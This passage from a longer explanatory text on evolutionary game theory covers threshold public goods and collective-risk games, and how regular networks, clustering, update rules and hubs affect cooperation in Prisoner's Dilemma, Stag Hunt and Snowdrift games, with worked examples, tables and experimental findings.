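Real groups contain a mixture of people, however, and some groups might do better than the average suggests. Wolff (2022), in *Predicting Voluntary Contributions by 'Revealed-Preference Nash-Equilibrium'*, treats the tables as people's preferences and looks for equilibria, in which each player gives the amount listed in her own table for what the others give. Among groups of three in which each member got back half of every contribution, 38 per cent of cases had an equilibrium with positive contributions, though these need not be large. A widely used model of people's dislike of unequal incomes predicted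 6 per cent. Wolff also found that the equilibria based on the tables predicted behaviour in eight sets of one-round experiments better than the rival models did.

Some groups therefore face something like a Stag Hunt, and Wolff's results suggest that they have trouble coordinating. When a player's group had several equilibria, 36 per cent of choices fitted the one that was best for everybody, another 36 per cent fitted none, and the rest fitted a middling equilibrium or the most pessimistic one. Wolff thinks that such disagreement may start the decline in contributions in repeated games, and that groups might do much better if they could first agree on which equilibrium to aim for.

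A single free-rider can also remove the good equilibrium. Suppose a group has one person who never gives and three who each give exactly the average of what the others gave in the previous round. If the three start at 20 tokens, they each give 13.3 in the next round, then 8.9, then 5.9. If 30 per cent of people are free-riders, only about a quarter of randomly formed groups of four contain none, so even people who would happily cooperate with one another have good reason to doubt that they are in such a group.

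### When later contributions are worth more

A public good can also be a Stag Hunt in its monetary payoffs, whatever the players' preferences, if the value of a contribution depends on how many other people contribute. Hauert and McAvoy think this is usually the case in nature, and they quote two other researchers' remark that nobody has reported a linear public good outside behavioural experiments.

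In their model, the factor r rises or falls steadily with the number of contributors. Suppose that in a group of five it is 2 with one contributor, 2.5 with two, and so on up to 4 with five. One contributor produces a pot of 2, two produce 5, three produce 9, four produce 14 and five produce 20. The fifth contribution adds 6 to the pot, and the contributor's share of that is 1.2, more than her stake of 1. The first adds only 2 and returns 0.4. A player therefore gains by contributing if all four others do, breaks even if three do, and loses if fewer do. In a well-mixed population the tipping point is 75 per cent contributors, as in Skyrms's Stag Hunt. If the factor were constant at 4, free-riding would be dominant.

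If the factor falls as more people contribute, the game can become a Snowdrift game instead. For example, if the factor falls steadily from 6 with one contributor to 3 with five, the first contribution returns 1.2 and the second returns 0.9. A player gains by contributing when nobody else does, and the population settles at about one contributor in six.

In all these versions, a free-rider earns more than the contributors in his own group by exactly the stake he kept. Contributors can still do better on average across the population, because a contributor's group always contains at least one contributor, while a free-rider may land in a group that produces nothing. Comparing members of the same group therefore does not show whether contributing raises a player's payoff. To find out, a player has to compare what her group would produce with and without her contribution.

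### Adding a provision point

Some goods require a minimum number of contributors. In Etosha National Park in Namibia, lionesses hunt with two animals driving the prey from the sides towards one or two others that lie in wait. This takes at least three lionesses and works even better with four. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, including Skyrms, 2009) uses this example to introduce a public goods game with a provision point M. If fewer than M people contribute, the group gets nothing and the contributors lose their stakes. With M or more contributors, the game works like the linear public goods game.

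The gain from contributing now depends on how many others do so:

- with fewer than M − 1 other contributors, it is −1, because the stake is wasted;
- with exactly M − 1, it is Mr/N − 1, because the player's contribution secures the whole good;
- with M or more, it is r/N − 1, as in the linear game.

In a game with five players, a provision point of three and r = 4, a player loses 1 by contributing if at most one other player does. She gains 1.4 by contributing if exactly two others do, and loses 0.2 if three or four do, because the group will get the good without her. She may therefore hold back out of fear that too few others will contribute, or out of greed if she expects that enough will. "Three in a boat, two must row" is a smaller game of the same kind, in which a passenger should row if exactly one of the others rows but can rest if both do.

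In a well-mixed population with a share x of contributors, a player's average gain from contributing weights these five values by how often she meets each number of contributors:

−(1 − x)⁴ − 4x(1 − x)³ + 1.4 × 6x²(1 − x)² − 0.2 × 4x³(1 − x) − 0.2x⁴

The gain is −0.61 at x = 0.2, since most groups fail. It is +0.21 at 0.6, because a player has about a 35 per cent chance of deciding whether her group succeeds. At 0.9 it is −0.13, because her contribution is hardly ever needed. The gain is zero at about 0.41 and again at about 0.82. Contributors die out if their share starts below 0.41. If it starts above 0.41 but below 1, the population moves to 0.82 and stays there, with roughly four contributors for every free-rider.

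The same population therefore faces the problem of a Stag Hunt when few people cooperate and the problem of a Snowdrift game when many do. The second problem is fairly mild here, since at the stable mixture about 95 per cent of groups reach the provision point and the average payoff is 2.38, compared with 3 if everyone contributed.

The provision point determines how the difficulty divides between the two problems. The table shows this for five players and r = 4.

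| Provision point (M) | Gain if 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others contribute | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the linear game) | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | none | contributors die out |
| 2 | −1, 0.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | none | contributors die out |
| 3 | −1, −1, 1.4, −0.2, −0.2 | 41% | 82% |
| 4 | −1, −1, −1, 2.2, −0.2 | 54% | 98% |
| 5 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 3 | 71% | 100% |

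A higher provision point makes cooperation harder to start but reduces the opportunity to free-ride afterwards. When everyone's contribution is necessary, nobody can free-ride and the game is a Stag Hunt. A low provision point can be worse than a higher one. With M = 2, for example, a player whose contribution is decisive gains only 0.6, and this happens too rarely to make up for her losses in other groups.

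In a supplement to their paper, Pacheco and colleagues proved that for any provision point M above 1 and below N, contributors always die out if the return r is below a critical value. For five players and M = 3, that value is about 3.31. When r is between 3.31 and 5, the population has a tipping point and a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders. When r is above 5, a contributor gets back more than they put in even if the group already has enough contributions, so a population past the tipping point goes all the way to full cooperation.

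The critical value is higher than one would expect from analysing a single group. With r = 3, the third contributor gains 0.8, so a fixed group with exactly three contributors is in equilibrium, and no member would gain by switching. A well-mixed population cannot maintain this arrangement because its groups form at random. Some groups have two contributors, who lose their stakes, and others have four or five, so some contributions return less than the stake. People who know who else is in their group and can agree on who will contribute could sustain a public good that would collapse among strangers.

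Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, show that the number of mixed states in which a population can rest in such a game equals the number of sign changes in the list of gains, or falls short of it by an even number. The gains for M = 5 change sign once, from minus to plus, so there is exactly one tipping point. For M = 3 they change sign twice, which allows either two such states or none. The first and last signs show whether universal free-riding and universal contributing, respectively, are stable.

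### Small populations

These results assume a very large population. In a small one, players who copy successful people may stop contributing even when contributing raises their own payoffs, because it also raises other people's payoffs.

The linear game shows this most simply. With groups of ten and r = 12, each contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to the contributor, so she gains 0.2 by contributing. It also gives 1.2 to each of the nine others in her group. If the whole population has 55 members, those nine gifts average out at 0.2 for each of the 54 other people, and contributors have no advantage over free-riders. In a smaller population contributors fall behind. In general, with Z people in the population, contributors earn more than free-riders only if

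r > N / (1 − (N − 1)/(Z − 1))

When the whole population is one group, free-riders earn more than contributors however high r is, because everyone gets the same share of the pot and free-riders also keep their stakes. A provision point doesn't change this.

Pacheco and colleagues worked out examples for larger populations, with groups of ten and a provision point of five. With r = 12, the only obstacle to contributing in a very large population is a tipping point. In a population of 20, contributors have an advantage only when they make up about half of it, and by 40 the pattern resembles that of a large population. With r = 8, the tipping point and the stable mixture appear together once the population exceeds a certain size. These results depend on players caring about relative payoffs, as they do when they copy whoever earns more. A player who chose the best reply would contribute whenever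 it raised her own payoff, however much it helped her rivals.

### Avoiding a loss together

A group may also contribute to prevent a disaster rather than to produce a gain. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on this in 2008, with climate change in mind. Six players each had 20 units of money, worth €2 apiece, and could put 0, 1 or 2 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least half of the group's money at the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they all risked losing it, with a probability that differed between groups.

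When the risk is 90 per cent, each player ends up with 10 units if everyone gives 10, and with an expected 2 if no one gives anything. In either case, no player can do better by changing their contribution alone, so this is a Stag Hunt. When the risk is 10 per cent, players who give nothing can expect to keep 18 units, so the target isn't worth reaching. Equal sharing becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds 50 per cent.

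People contributed more when the risk was high. But Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that most groups narrowly missed the target, which is the worst possible result because the players lose their contributions and still face the risk. Even players who all want to reach the target may disagree about who should pay. At a risk of 90 per cent, any division that exactly meets the target is an equilibrium as long as nobody gives more than 18 of her 20 units, so a player can hope that others will cover her share.

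In Santos and Pacheco (2011), *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, the game has a single round and two choices. A contributor gives up a fixed fraction c of her money, and a group with fewer than M contributors faces the risk of losing the rest. Contributing changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 others contribute. The average gain from contributing, as a fraction of a player's money, is therefore

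(risk) × (chance that exactly M − 1 others contribute) − c

In a group of six that needs three contributors, one player's contribution decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other five contribute, and the chance of that is never higher than 34.6 per cent. If contributing costs 10 per cent of what a player stands to lose, contributors die out unless the risk of that loss when the group falls short is above about 29 per cent.

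| Risk of losing everything | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | contributors die out |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 100% | 12% | 74% |

Greater risk makes cooperation easier to start and more common afterwards. At a risk of 25 per cent, everyone would still be better off if all contributed, since each would keep 90 per cent of her money instead of an expected 75 per cent. But each player's contribution changes the outcome too rarely for her to gain by making it.

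Santos and Pacheco also modelled a population of 50 whose members sometimes switch strategy at random. When the risk was high, contributors prevailed most of the time, whatever the starting point. Random mistakes favoured hare in Skyrms's Stag Hunt, where the tipping point is 75 per cent. In Santos and Pacheco's game, the tipping point is about 12 per cent when loss is certain, so half a dozen people contributing by chance can be enough to lead the rest to contribute.

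Small groups do better in this model, even if the number of contributors needed grows in proportion to the group. When failure means certain loss, contributing costs 10 per cent and half the group must contribute, groups of four have a tipping point of 4 per cent and a stable share of 80 per cent, compared with 27 and 65 per cent for groups of twelve. One person's contribution is less likely to decide the outcome in a larger group. Santos and Pacheco conclude that several local agreements may work better against climate change than one world summit. Their conclusion is less convincing for climate change than for a local flood defence, because a group in the model is safe once it reaches its own target, whereas a region that cuts its emissions still suffers if the others don't.

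When the game has many rounds, players also have to decide when to contribute. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated players whose contributions could depend on how much the group had given so far. At high risk, the most successful players gave nothing in the first half of the game and their full fair share in the second. Groups at 90 per cent risk reached the target more than 80 per cent of the time. Low early contributions therefore don't necessarily mean that a group will fail, since players may be waiting to give later. When early contributions earned enough interest, players gave mainly in the first half instead.

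Uncertainty about the target did more damage. In one set of simulations, players who knew the target reached it 95 per cent of the time. Random variation in the target lowered this to 80 per cent, and larger variation to 50 per cent. A player who doesn't know the target can't tell whether her contribution will be decisive. Some simulated players gave too much, while others gave nothing. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, found more generally that the way risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

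The mix of player types seen in the linear game matters here too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment in which people got better results when they could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects. The messages did not change the behavior of committed free-riders, but the more cooperative players kept contributing for longer when their group had fallen behind.

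Most of these studies also treat the risk as fixed. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* questions this assumption, arguing that people's perception of a risk will change as policies do. In Santos and Pacheco's example, a population that cooperates because it believes the risk is 50 per cent would stop if a run of successes persuaded it that the risk was only 25 per cent.

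## What a network of equal contacts does to each two-person game

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors face the same mixture of partners, so defectors always earn more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On a network, players may be connected mostly to others who play the same way. Cooperators can then earn more on average than defectors, even though each cooperator would earn more by defecting. The effect is easiest to study on networks where every player has the same number of contacts, k, so nobody is a hub.

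### How clusters protect cooperators

Martin Nowak and Robert May demonstrated the effect in 1992 with players who had no memory and made no plans. *Individual strategy update and emergence of cooperation in social networks* (Roca, Sánchez and Cuesta, 2012) describes the set-up. Each player occupied a cell of a square grid and played the same strategy against all eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1, defecting against a cooperator earned T, and the other two payoffs were 0. After each round, players copied their highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than they had, a rule called unconditional imitation. Many cooperators survived even when T was large.

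For example, suppose T is 1.3 and everyone cooperates except one defector. This calculation leaves out the games that Nowak and May's players also played against themselves. The defector earns 8 × 1.3 = 10.4, more than anyone else, so all eight neighbours copy her. The nine defectors now form a three-by-three block. Those at the corners do best, with five cooperating neighbours and a payoff of 6.5, but a cooperator who touches the block only at its corner earns 7. The corner players therefore go back to cooperating, and those in the middle of each side follow a round later, leaving a single defector. The block keeps growing to nine and shrinking to one, and never spreads further.

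At T = 1.5 the corner defectors earn 7.5 points, so they keep defecting and the block stops changing. Defection starts to spread from the corners only when T is above 1.6, because the corner defectors then earn more than the 8 points of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators.

Cooperators can also spread. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, each defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T, while each cooperator has five and earns 5 + 3S. The defectors switch if the cooperators earn more, which requires T − S < 5/3. In simulations with this copying rule, Roca and colleagues found that the line T − S = 5/3 is also the main boundary between payoffs that lead to full cooperation and payoffs that lead to full defection.

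Nowak and May set both S and P to 0, so a player lost nothing by cooperating with a defector. Their game therefore had greed but practically no fear, which puts it on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift.

### The rule b/c > k

In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, found a condition that applies to many networks. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c for each of her contacts, who each receive a benefit b. Defectors neither pay nor give anything. This makes R = b − c, T = b, P = 0 and S = −c, so greed and fear both equal c.

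Players change by what biologists call death-birth updating. One player, chosen at random, dies, and her contacts compete to fill the vacancy with their own strategy. Among people, this could represent someone who abandons her strategy and takes up a contact's. A contact with a higher payoff has a better chance of winning, but only slightly better, because the model assumes weak selection: the game is one of many things that affect a player's success. Under these assumptions, selection favours cooperation if

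b/c > k

With four contacts each, an act of cooperation has to give its recipient more than four times what it costs.

"Favours" has a narrow meaning here. If payoffs made no difference, a single cooperator's strategy would have a 1/N chance of eventually taking over a population of N. When the rule holds, that chance is higher than 1/N, and the chance for a lone defector among cooperators is lower than 1/N. In a population of 100, a single cooperator's strategy therefore has a better than 1 per cent chance of taking over, but may still fail most of the time.

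The rule follows from how copying clusters strategies on a network. When selection is weak, players copy their contacts almost at random, so neighbours often share a strategy because one copied it from the other. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) explains that these clusters form in any game. If a share x of the population cooperates, the chance that a given contact cooperates is x + (1 − x)/(k − 1) for a cooperator and x − x/(k − 1) for a defector. With four contacts (k = 4) and 30 per cent cooperators, these chances are 53 and 20 per cent.

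The two chances always differ by 1/(k − 1). Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same vacancy. Each has k − 1 other contacts, so the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating contact than the defector. That contact is worth b to her, but she loses c for each of her k contacts. Her advantage is therefore b − ck, which is positive when b/c is greater than k. Extra contacts make cooperation harder because they increase her total loss, while she still has only one more cooperating contact than the defector.

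The condition depends on the update rule, and even small changes to the rule matter. If a player can also keep her own strategy when she compares herself with her contacts, which Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation updating, the ratio has to exceed k + 2. Under birth-death updating, a successful player is chosen from the whole population, and her strategy then replaces that of a random contact. Cooperation never gains from the network under this rule, because neighbouring cooperators and defectors compete directly. The cooperator has one more cooperator among her other contacts than the defector has among hers, but the defector also has the cooperator as a contact, so they receive equal benefits and only the cooperator bears the cost. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that the network gives cooperation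 no advantage under birth-death updating for any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulated runs per setting, in populations of 100 and 500 with two to ten contacts each. Cooperation needed a ratio above k in every type of network, and somewhat more than that in the smaller population. The fit was slightly worse where players had different numbers of contacts. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) later extended the approach to networks whose links differ in strength, replacing k with an "effective degree".

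### The network as a change in payoffs

The rule covers only games in which greed and fear are equal. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, extended the analysis to all two-person games and found that the network acts like a change in the payoffs. With R = 1 and P = 0, a population on a large random network evolves as a well-mixed population would if S were S + Δ and T were T − Δ. The game with the altered payoffs is the effective game. The size of Δ depends on the update rule:

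- death-birth: Δ = (k + S − T + 1) / ((k + 1)(k − 2))
- imitation: Δ = (k + 3 + 3(S − T)) / ((k + 3)(k − 2))
- pairwise comparison: Δ = (S − T + 1) / (k − 2)

Pairwise comparison is the Fermi rule with a small β, and it gives the same result as birth-death updating. (Roca and colleagues reprint the formulas for death-birth and imitation with the two names exchanged.)

A positive Δ lowers greed and fear by the same amount. In a Stag Hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.7, the tipping point in a well-mixed population is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent stag hunters. With four contacts each and death-birth updating, Δ is 3.8/10 = 0.38, so fear falls from 0.5 to 0.12 and the tipping point falls to 0.12/0.8, or 15 per cent. A population that starts with 20 per cent stag hunters therefore ends up hunting stag, whereas it would have ended up hunting hare if well mixed.

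If the players, payoffs and contacts stay the same but players copy by pairwise comparison, the game moves in the opposite direction. Δ is now −0.2/2 = −0.1, so fear rises to 0.6 and the tipping point to 75 per cent.

The formula for pairwise comparison can be rewritten as minus the sum of greed and fear, divided by k − 2. In a Stag Hunt, greed is negative. When hare is risk-dominant, the tipping point is above one half and the sum is positive, so the network makes stag hunting harder to start. When stag is risk-dominant, the network makes it easier. A tipping point of exactly one half does not move. Pairwise comparison on a network thus strengthens whichever equilibrium was already risk-dominant, whereas death-birth updating can overturn risk dominance.

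Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example in which hunting stag together yields a, hunting it alone yields 0, and hunting hare yields 1 beside a stag hunter and 2 beside another hare hunter. In a well-mixed population, stag prevails from more than half of all starting shares of stag hunters only if a is above 3. On a network where each player has four contacts and strategies spread by death-birth updating, the threshold is 2.6.

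The b/c rule follows from the same formulas, as two Prisoner's Dilemmas with four contacts and death-birth updating show. When b/c is 5, greed and fear are both 0.25 on the scale where R = 1 and P = 0. Δ is 0.35, and subtracting it makes both negative, so the effective game is Harmony and cooperators take over. When b/c is 3, greed and fear are both 0.5 and Δ is only 0.30. Subtracting it leaves both at 0.2, so the effective game is a milder Prisoner's Dilemma, which still ends in full defection.

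The table gives the outcomes for these and two other games, all with four contacts per player.

| Game (R, T, P, S) | Well-mixed | Death-birth | Imitation | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, b/c = 5 (4, 5, 0, −1) | all defect | all cooperate | all defect | all defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, b/c = 3 (2, 3, 0, −1) | all defect | all defect | all defect | all defect |
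| Stag Hunt (1, 0.7, 0, −0.5) | tipping point 62.5% | 15% | 32% | 75% |
| Stag Hunt, Skyrms (4, 3, 3, 0) | tipping point 75% | 70% | 79% | all hunt hare |
| Snowdrift (3, 5, 0, 1) | 33% cooperate | 70% | 55% | 17% |

The network helps stag hunters only slightly in Skyrms's Stag Hunt, even under death-birth updating, because a Δ of 0.2 makes little difference to a fear of 3. A network therefore does not guarantee stag hunting when the hare is valuable.

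In the two Prisoner's Dilemmas in the table, greed and fear are equal, so the network removes both or neither. When they are unequal, it can remove one and leave the other. For example, with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.6 and S = −0.1, greed is larger than fear. Four contacts and death-birth updating turn this into a Snowdrift game in which 46 per cent of players cooperate. If T is 1.1 and S is −0.6, fear is larger, and the effective game is a Stag Hunt with a tipping point of 54 per cent cooperation. Ohtsuki and Nowak found both results in their examples with three contacts. A Prisoner's Dilemma on a network may therefore have two stable outcomes, and a population that starts with few cooperators can fail to reach the better one.

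All these effects weaken as players gain contacts. In the Stag Hunt with a tipping point of 62.5 per cent, death-birth updating lowers the tipping point to 15 per cent when each player has four contacts, 44 per cent with eight and 56 per cent with twenty.

The formulas assume weak selection, a very large population and at least three contacts per player. Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, describes the equation as a very good approximation for large networks with negligible clustering. Nowak and May's grid and most villages and offices are too clustered to meet that condition.

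### Simulations of all the games together

To see what happens with clustering and strong selection, Roca and colleagues simulated 10,000 players in each of 1,681 games. They set R = 1 and P = 0, and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They ran each game 100 times, with 10,000 rounds per run, usually starting with half the players cooperating.

Each player had four, six or eight contacts, either on a regular grid or on a random network. Earlier studies had often compared grids only with well-mixed populations. By adding random networks with the same number of contacts, Roca and colleagues could separate the effect of having few partners from that of the grid's shape. Clustering was zero on the grid with four contacts, 40 per cent with six and 43 per cent with eight.

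The grid with four contacts produced much the same results as a random network with four contacts. The grids with six and eight contacts had much larger effects than the matching random networks. These were the results on the two clustered grids:

| Update rule | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | large gain in cooperation | almost no change | moderate loss |
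| Multiple replicator rule | large gain | almost no change | moderate loss |
| Moran rule | small gain | almost no change | little change |
| Unconditional imitation | nearly full cooperation | clear gain | clear gain |

The multiple replicator rule compares a player with all her contacts at once instead of with one chosen at random. The grid raised cooperation under every rule only in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the increase in cooperation that Nowak and May had found depended on players always copying the neighbour with the highest payoff.

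This contradicted what many researchers believed. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, a review by Doebeli and Hauert (2005), had called the survival of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma "a robust phenomenon", although it noted that the range of payoffs in which cooperation survived depended on the update rule. An earlier set of simulations by Hauert had also supported this view, but Roca and colleagues objected that it had stopped after 48 rounds. They found that populations of that size needed well over 1,000 rounds to settle.

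Part of the disagreement is about how many games to count. Roca and colleagues averaged over every Prisoner's Dilemma in their range, including many with severe greed and fear. With eight contacts, the b/c rule requires greed and fear each to be below about 0.14, which is true of only 2 per cent of the range. A network could help cooperation in all of these games and still leave the average almost unchanged. The average is the better guide to whether networks generally sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the payoffs matter more for a particular game.

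### Why clustering helps stag hunters

One of the simulated Stag Hunts had T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, which puts the tipping point at 65 per cent stag hunters. A well-mixed population that starts with half its members hunting stag would end up hunting hare. On the grid with eight contacts and the replicator rule, a population with the same starting share ended up all hunting stag.

The process starts with chance differences between neighbourhoods. If half the players hunt stag and are placed at random, about one player in seven has at least six stag hunters among her eight contacts, which is above the tipping point. Stag hunters in these neighbourhoods earn more than nearby hare hunters, who start to copy them, while isolated stag hunters switch to hare.

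A new stag hunter then needs enough stag-hunting contacts of her own, and clustering provides them. On the grid with eight contacts, two players who are side by side share four contacts, and two who touch diagonally share two. A player who copies a successful stag hunter is therefore likely to be in contact already with some of the stag hunters that player succeeded with. She does well too, her other contacts copy her, and the group of stag hunters grows. On the grid with four contacts, two neighbours share no contacts, so a new stag hunter's other contacts may all hunt hare.

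Clustering also explains an older disagreement. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod concluded in 2001 that keeping the same partners mattered but the grid's layout did not, because random networks did just as well. Ifti and colleagues later found that clustering was decisive. Roca and colleagues point out that Cohen's group used grids with four contacts per player, which have no clustering, while Ifti's group used grids with eight.

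When Roca and colleagues rewired each link in the grids with a probability of 1 per cent, the resulting long-distance links helped clusters to spread faster but hardly changed the final level of cooperation under any of the rules. Huberman and Glance had objected in 1993 that cooperation disappeared from one of Nowak and May's games when players changed strategy one at a time instead of all at once. In Roca and colleagues' wider set of simulations, this timing made little difference in most games and mattered mainly for some Snowdrift games with unconditional imitation.

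The strength of selection mattered more. Under both the replicator rule and pairwise comparison, a player looks at one random contact. Yet a clustered grid with the replicator rule helped stag hunters in games where the formula for pairwise comparison predicts a network would hurt them. With weak selection, players copy almost at random, so a successful cluster does not reliably convert its neighbours. When Roca and colleagues weakened selection by lowering β in the Fermi rule, the effect of the grid shrank. It also became the same for any Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift game made by swapping its greed and fear, as the formula predicts.

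### Why Snowdrift can lose cooperation

Cooperation looks easier to sustain in Snowdrift than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because some cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population. Hauert and Doebeli therefore surprised their colleagues in 2004 when they found that a grid often reduced cooperation in Snowdrift. With eight contacts per player, the replicator rule and S = 2 − T, the grid slightly increased cooperation when T was close to 1, but reduced it below the well-mixed level at medium and high T.

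Clusters work against cooperators here because a player does best by doing the opposite of her partner. When several cooperators gather, the defectors around them gain more than they do, so some of the cooperators switch to defection and the cluster breaks up before it can grow. The remaining cooperators still tend to be near one another, so cooperators make up a larger share of their contacts than of the population. Roca and colleagues argue that switching stops when this local share reaches x*, leaving the population's share below x*. The argument is rough, because cooperators make up a smaller share of defectors' contacts than of the population. In a Stag Hunt, a local surplus of cooperators can instead push a neighbourhood past the tipping point.

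In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli had reported the opposite result for the same type of game, with more cooperation on the grid. Their players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, a rule called unconditional imitation, whereas Hauert and Doebeli's compared themselves with a random neighbour. Roca and colleagues reproduced both results by changing the rule. Under unconditional imitation, the edge of a cluster of cooperators advances evenly, as in Nowak and May's Prisoner's Dilemma, and defectors cannot break the cluster up.

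Ohtsuki and Nowak find a similar split under weak selection. In the Snowdrift game, b is the value of getting home and c is the cost of clearing the snow, which two shovellers share equally. Death-birth and imitation updating always raise cooperation in this game. Pairwise comparison raises it if b/c is above 1.5 and lowers it if b/c is below 1.5, whatever the number of contacts. The Snowdrift game in the table above has a b/c of 1.25, and pairwise comparison lowers the share of cooperators from 33 to 17 per cent.

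### Testing the rule on people

Until 2014, laboratory experiments had found no sign that fixed networks help people cooperate. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues suspected that most of those experiments had used payoffs too unfavourable to cooperation for a network to help. They arranged people in a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three players on either side. In every round, a player could keep her points or give up 10 points per contact so that each contact received b points. She had to make the same choice for all her contacts, and afterwards she saw what each had chosen and earned.

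In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds, each with two contacts and a b/c of 6. A cooperator gave up 20 points and each contact gained 60, so someone whose contacts both cooperated earned 100 by cooperating and 120 by defecting. Players in some groups kept the same positions, while those in the others changed places at random before every round. Cooperation stayed high and steady in the fixed groups but declined in the shuffled ones. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the second half of the game about 4 per cent of the time.

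The second experiment tested the rule with 1,163 people recruited online. Its nine versions combined two, four or six contacts with a ratio of 2, 4 or 6. Four groups of about 24 people played each version for 15 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. The ratio exceeded the number of contacts in three versions: two contacts with a ratio of 4 or 6, and four contacts with a ratio of 6.

In those three versions, cooperation fell a little at first and then held steady through the second half. In the other six it kept falling. Cooperation in the last round was higher when the ratio was above k than when it was exactly k, but did not differ significantly between ratios equal to k and ratios below it. The gap remained when Rand and colleagues controlled for the generally higher ratios in the three successful versions. Cooperation declined again when they shuffled the players' positions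 in the same three versions.

The arrangement of players changed much as the theory predicts. When b/c was above k, cooperators soon had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more. In the other versions, no clusters of cooperators formed and defectors earned more. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c was above k, compared with 14.1 per cent in the other versions. These spontaneous defections break up clusters, so they raise the ratio that cooperation needs. At a rate of 5.1 per cent, the theoretical requirement is 3.35 with two contacts and 4.99 with four. All three versions with b/c above k met it.

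Most of the earlier experiments had not met the condition. Traulsen and colleagues, for example, had used a ratio of 3 with four contacts. Rand and colleagues used a generalised ratio to include games without a simple cost and benefit. It can be written as (R + T − P − S) divided by the sum of greed and fear. One experiment by Grujić and colleagues had a ratio of 5.67 but gave each player eight contacts.

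Two earlier experiments met the condition but found no stable cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used a ratio of 5.67 in two networks, one with four contacts per person and the other with about three on average. Rand and colleagues reply that this study had only one group for each network, and that its participants were high-school students who may have experimented more. They also note that people in the other experiment, by Kirchkamp and Nagel, had to work out the payoffs from experience. These explanations are reasonable, but Rand and colleagues offered them after the results were known, and the first experiment still counts somewhat against the rule.

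It is also unclear why the rule worked. Its derivation assumes that players copy their neighbours and barely respond to payoffs, but these participants played repeatedly with the same people and could return or withhold favours. As Rand and colleagues note, b/c > k is also the condition under which a cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour has a positive payoff, since she receives b and gives up ck. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore produce the same pattern without copying anyone.

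## What hubs do, and how a Prisoner's Dilemma can come to behave like a Stag Hunt

When everyone has the same number of contacts, a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma can earn more than a defector only by having more cooperating contacts. When degrees differ, she may also earn more because she plays more games. Suppose that R = 1 and P = 0, that a cooperator has N₁ contacts and a defector N₂, and that each has N_D contacts who defect. Santos and colleagues write their total payoffs as

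cooperator: N₁ + (S − 1)N_D

defector: (N₂ − N_D)T

If N₁ and N₂ are equal, the defector always earns more. But with T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and two defecting contacts each, a cooperator with 20 contacts earns 17.6 and a defector with four contacts earns 3. A defector with 20 contacts would earn 27, so having many contacts helps both strategies. Hubs favour cooperation because their contacts start to copy them, which raises a cooperating hub's earnings and lowers a defecting hub's.

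### What happens around a hub

The table shows what a hub with 20 contacts earns with the same T and S.

| Contacts who cooperate | A cooperating hub earns | A defecting hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 15 | 14 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 0 | −4 | 0 |

Suppose that half of the hub's contacts cooperate at first, and that each contact has four contacts of its own. Each of the hub's contacts can earn at most 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is less than the hub earns whether it cooperates or defects. Under the replicator rule, the hub therefore keeps its strategy, and its contacts gradually adopt it. As they do, a cooperating hub's payoff rises from 8 towards 20, while a defecting hub's falls from 15 towards 0 because the cooperators it was exploiting become defectors. Eventually, one of the defecting hub's contacts may earn more than it does.

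If a cooperating hub and a defecting hub are linked, the defecting hub has the higher payoff at the start, and the cooperating hub might copy it. But a hub with 20 contacts compares itself with the other hub only once in 20 rounds on average, while a player with four contacts compares itself with its hub once in four. The hubs' contacts with few links therefore usually have time to change first. Once 15 of the cooperating hub's contacts cooperate and only five of the defecting hub's do, the cooperating hub earns 14 and the defecting hub 7.5. The defecting hub may then switch to cooperating, and its contacts follow.

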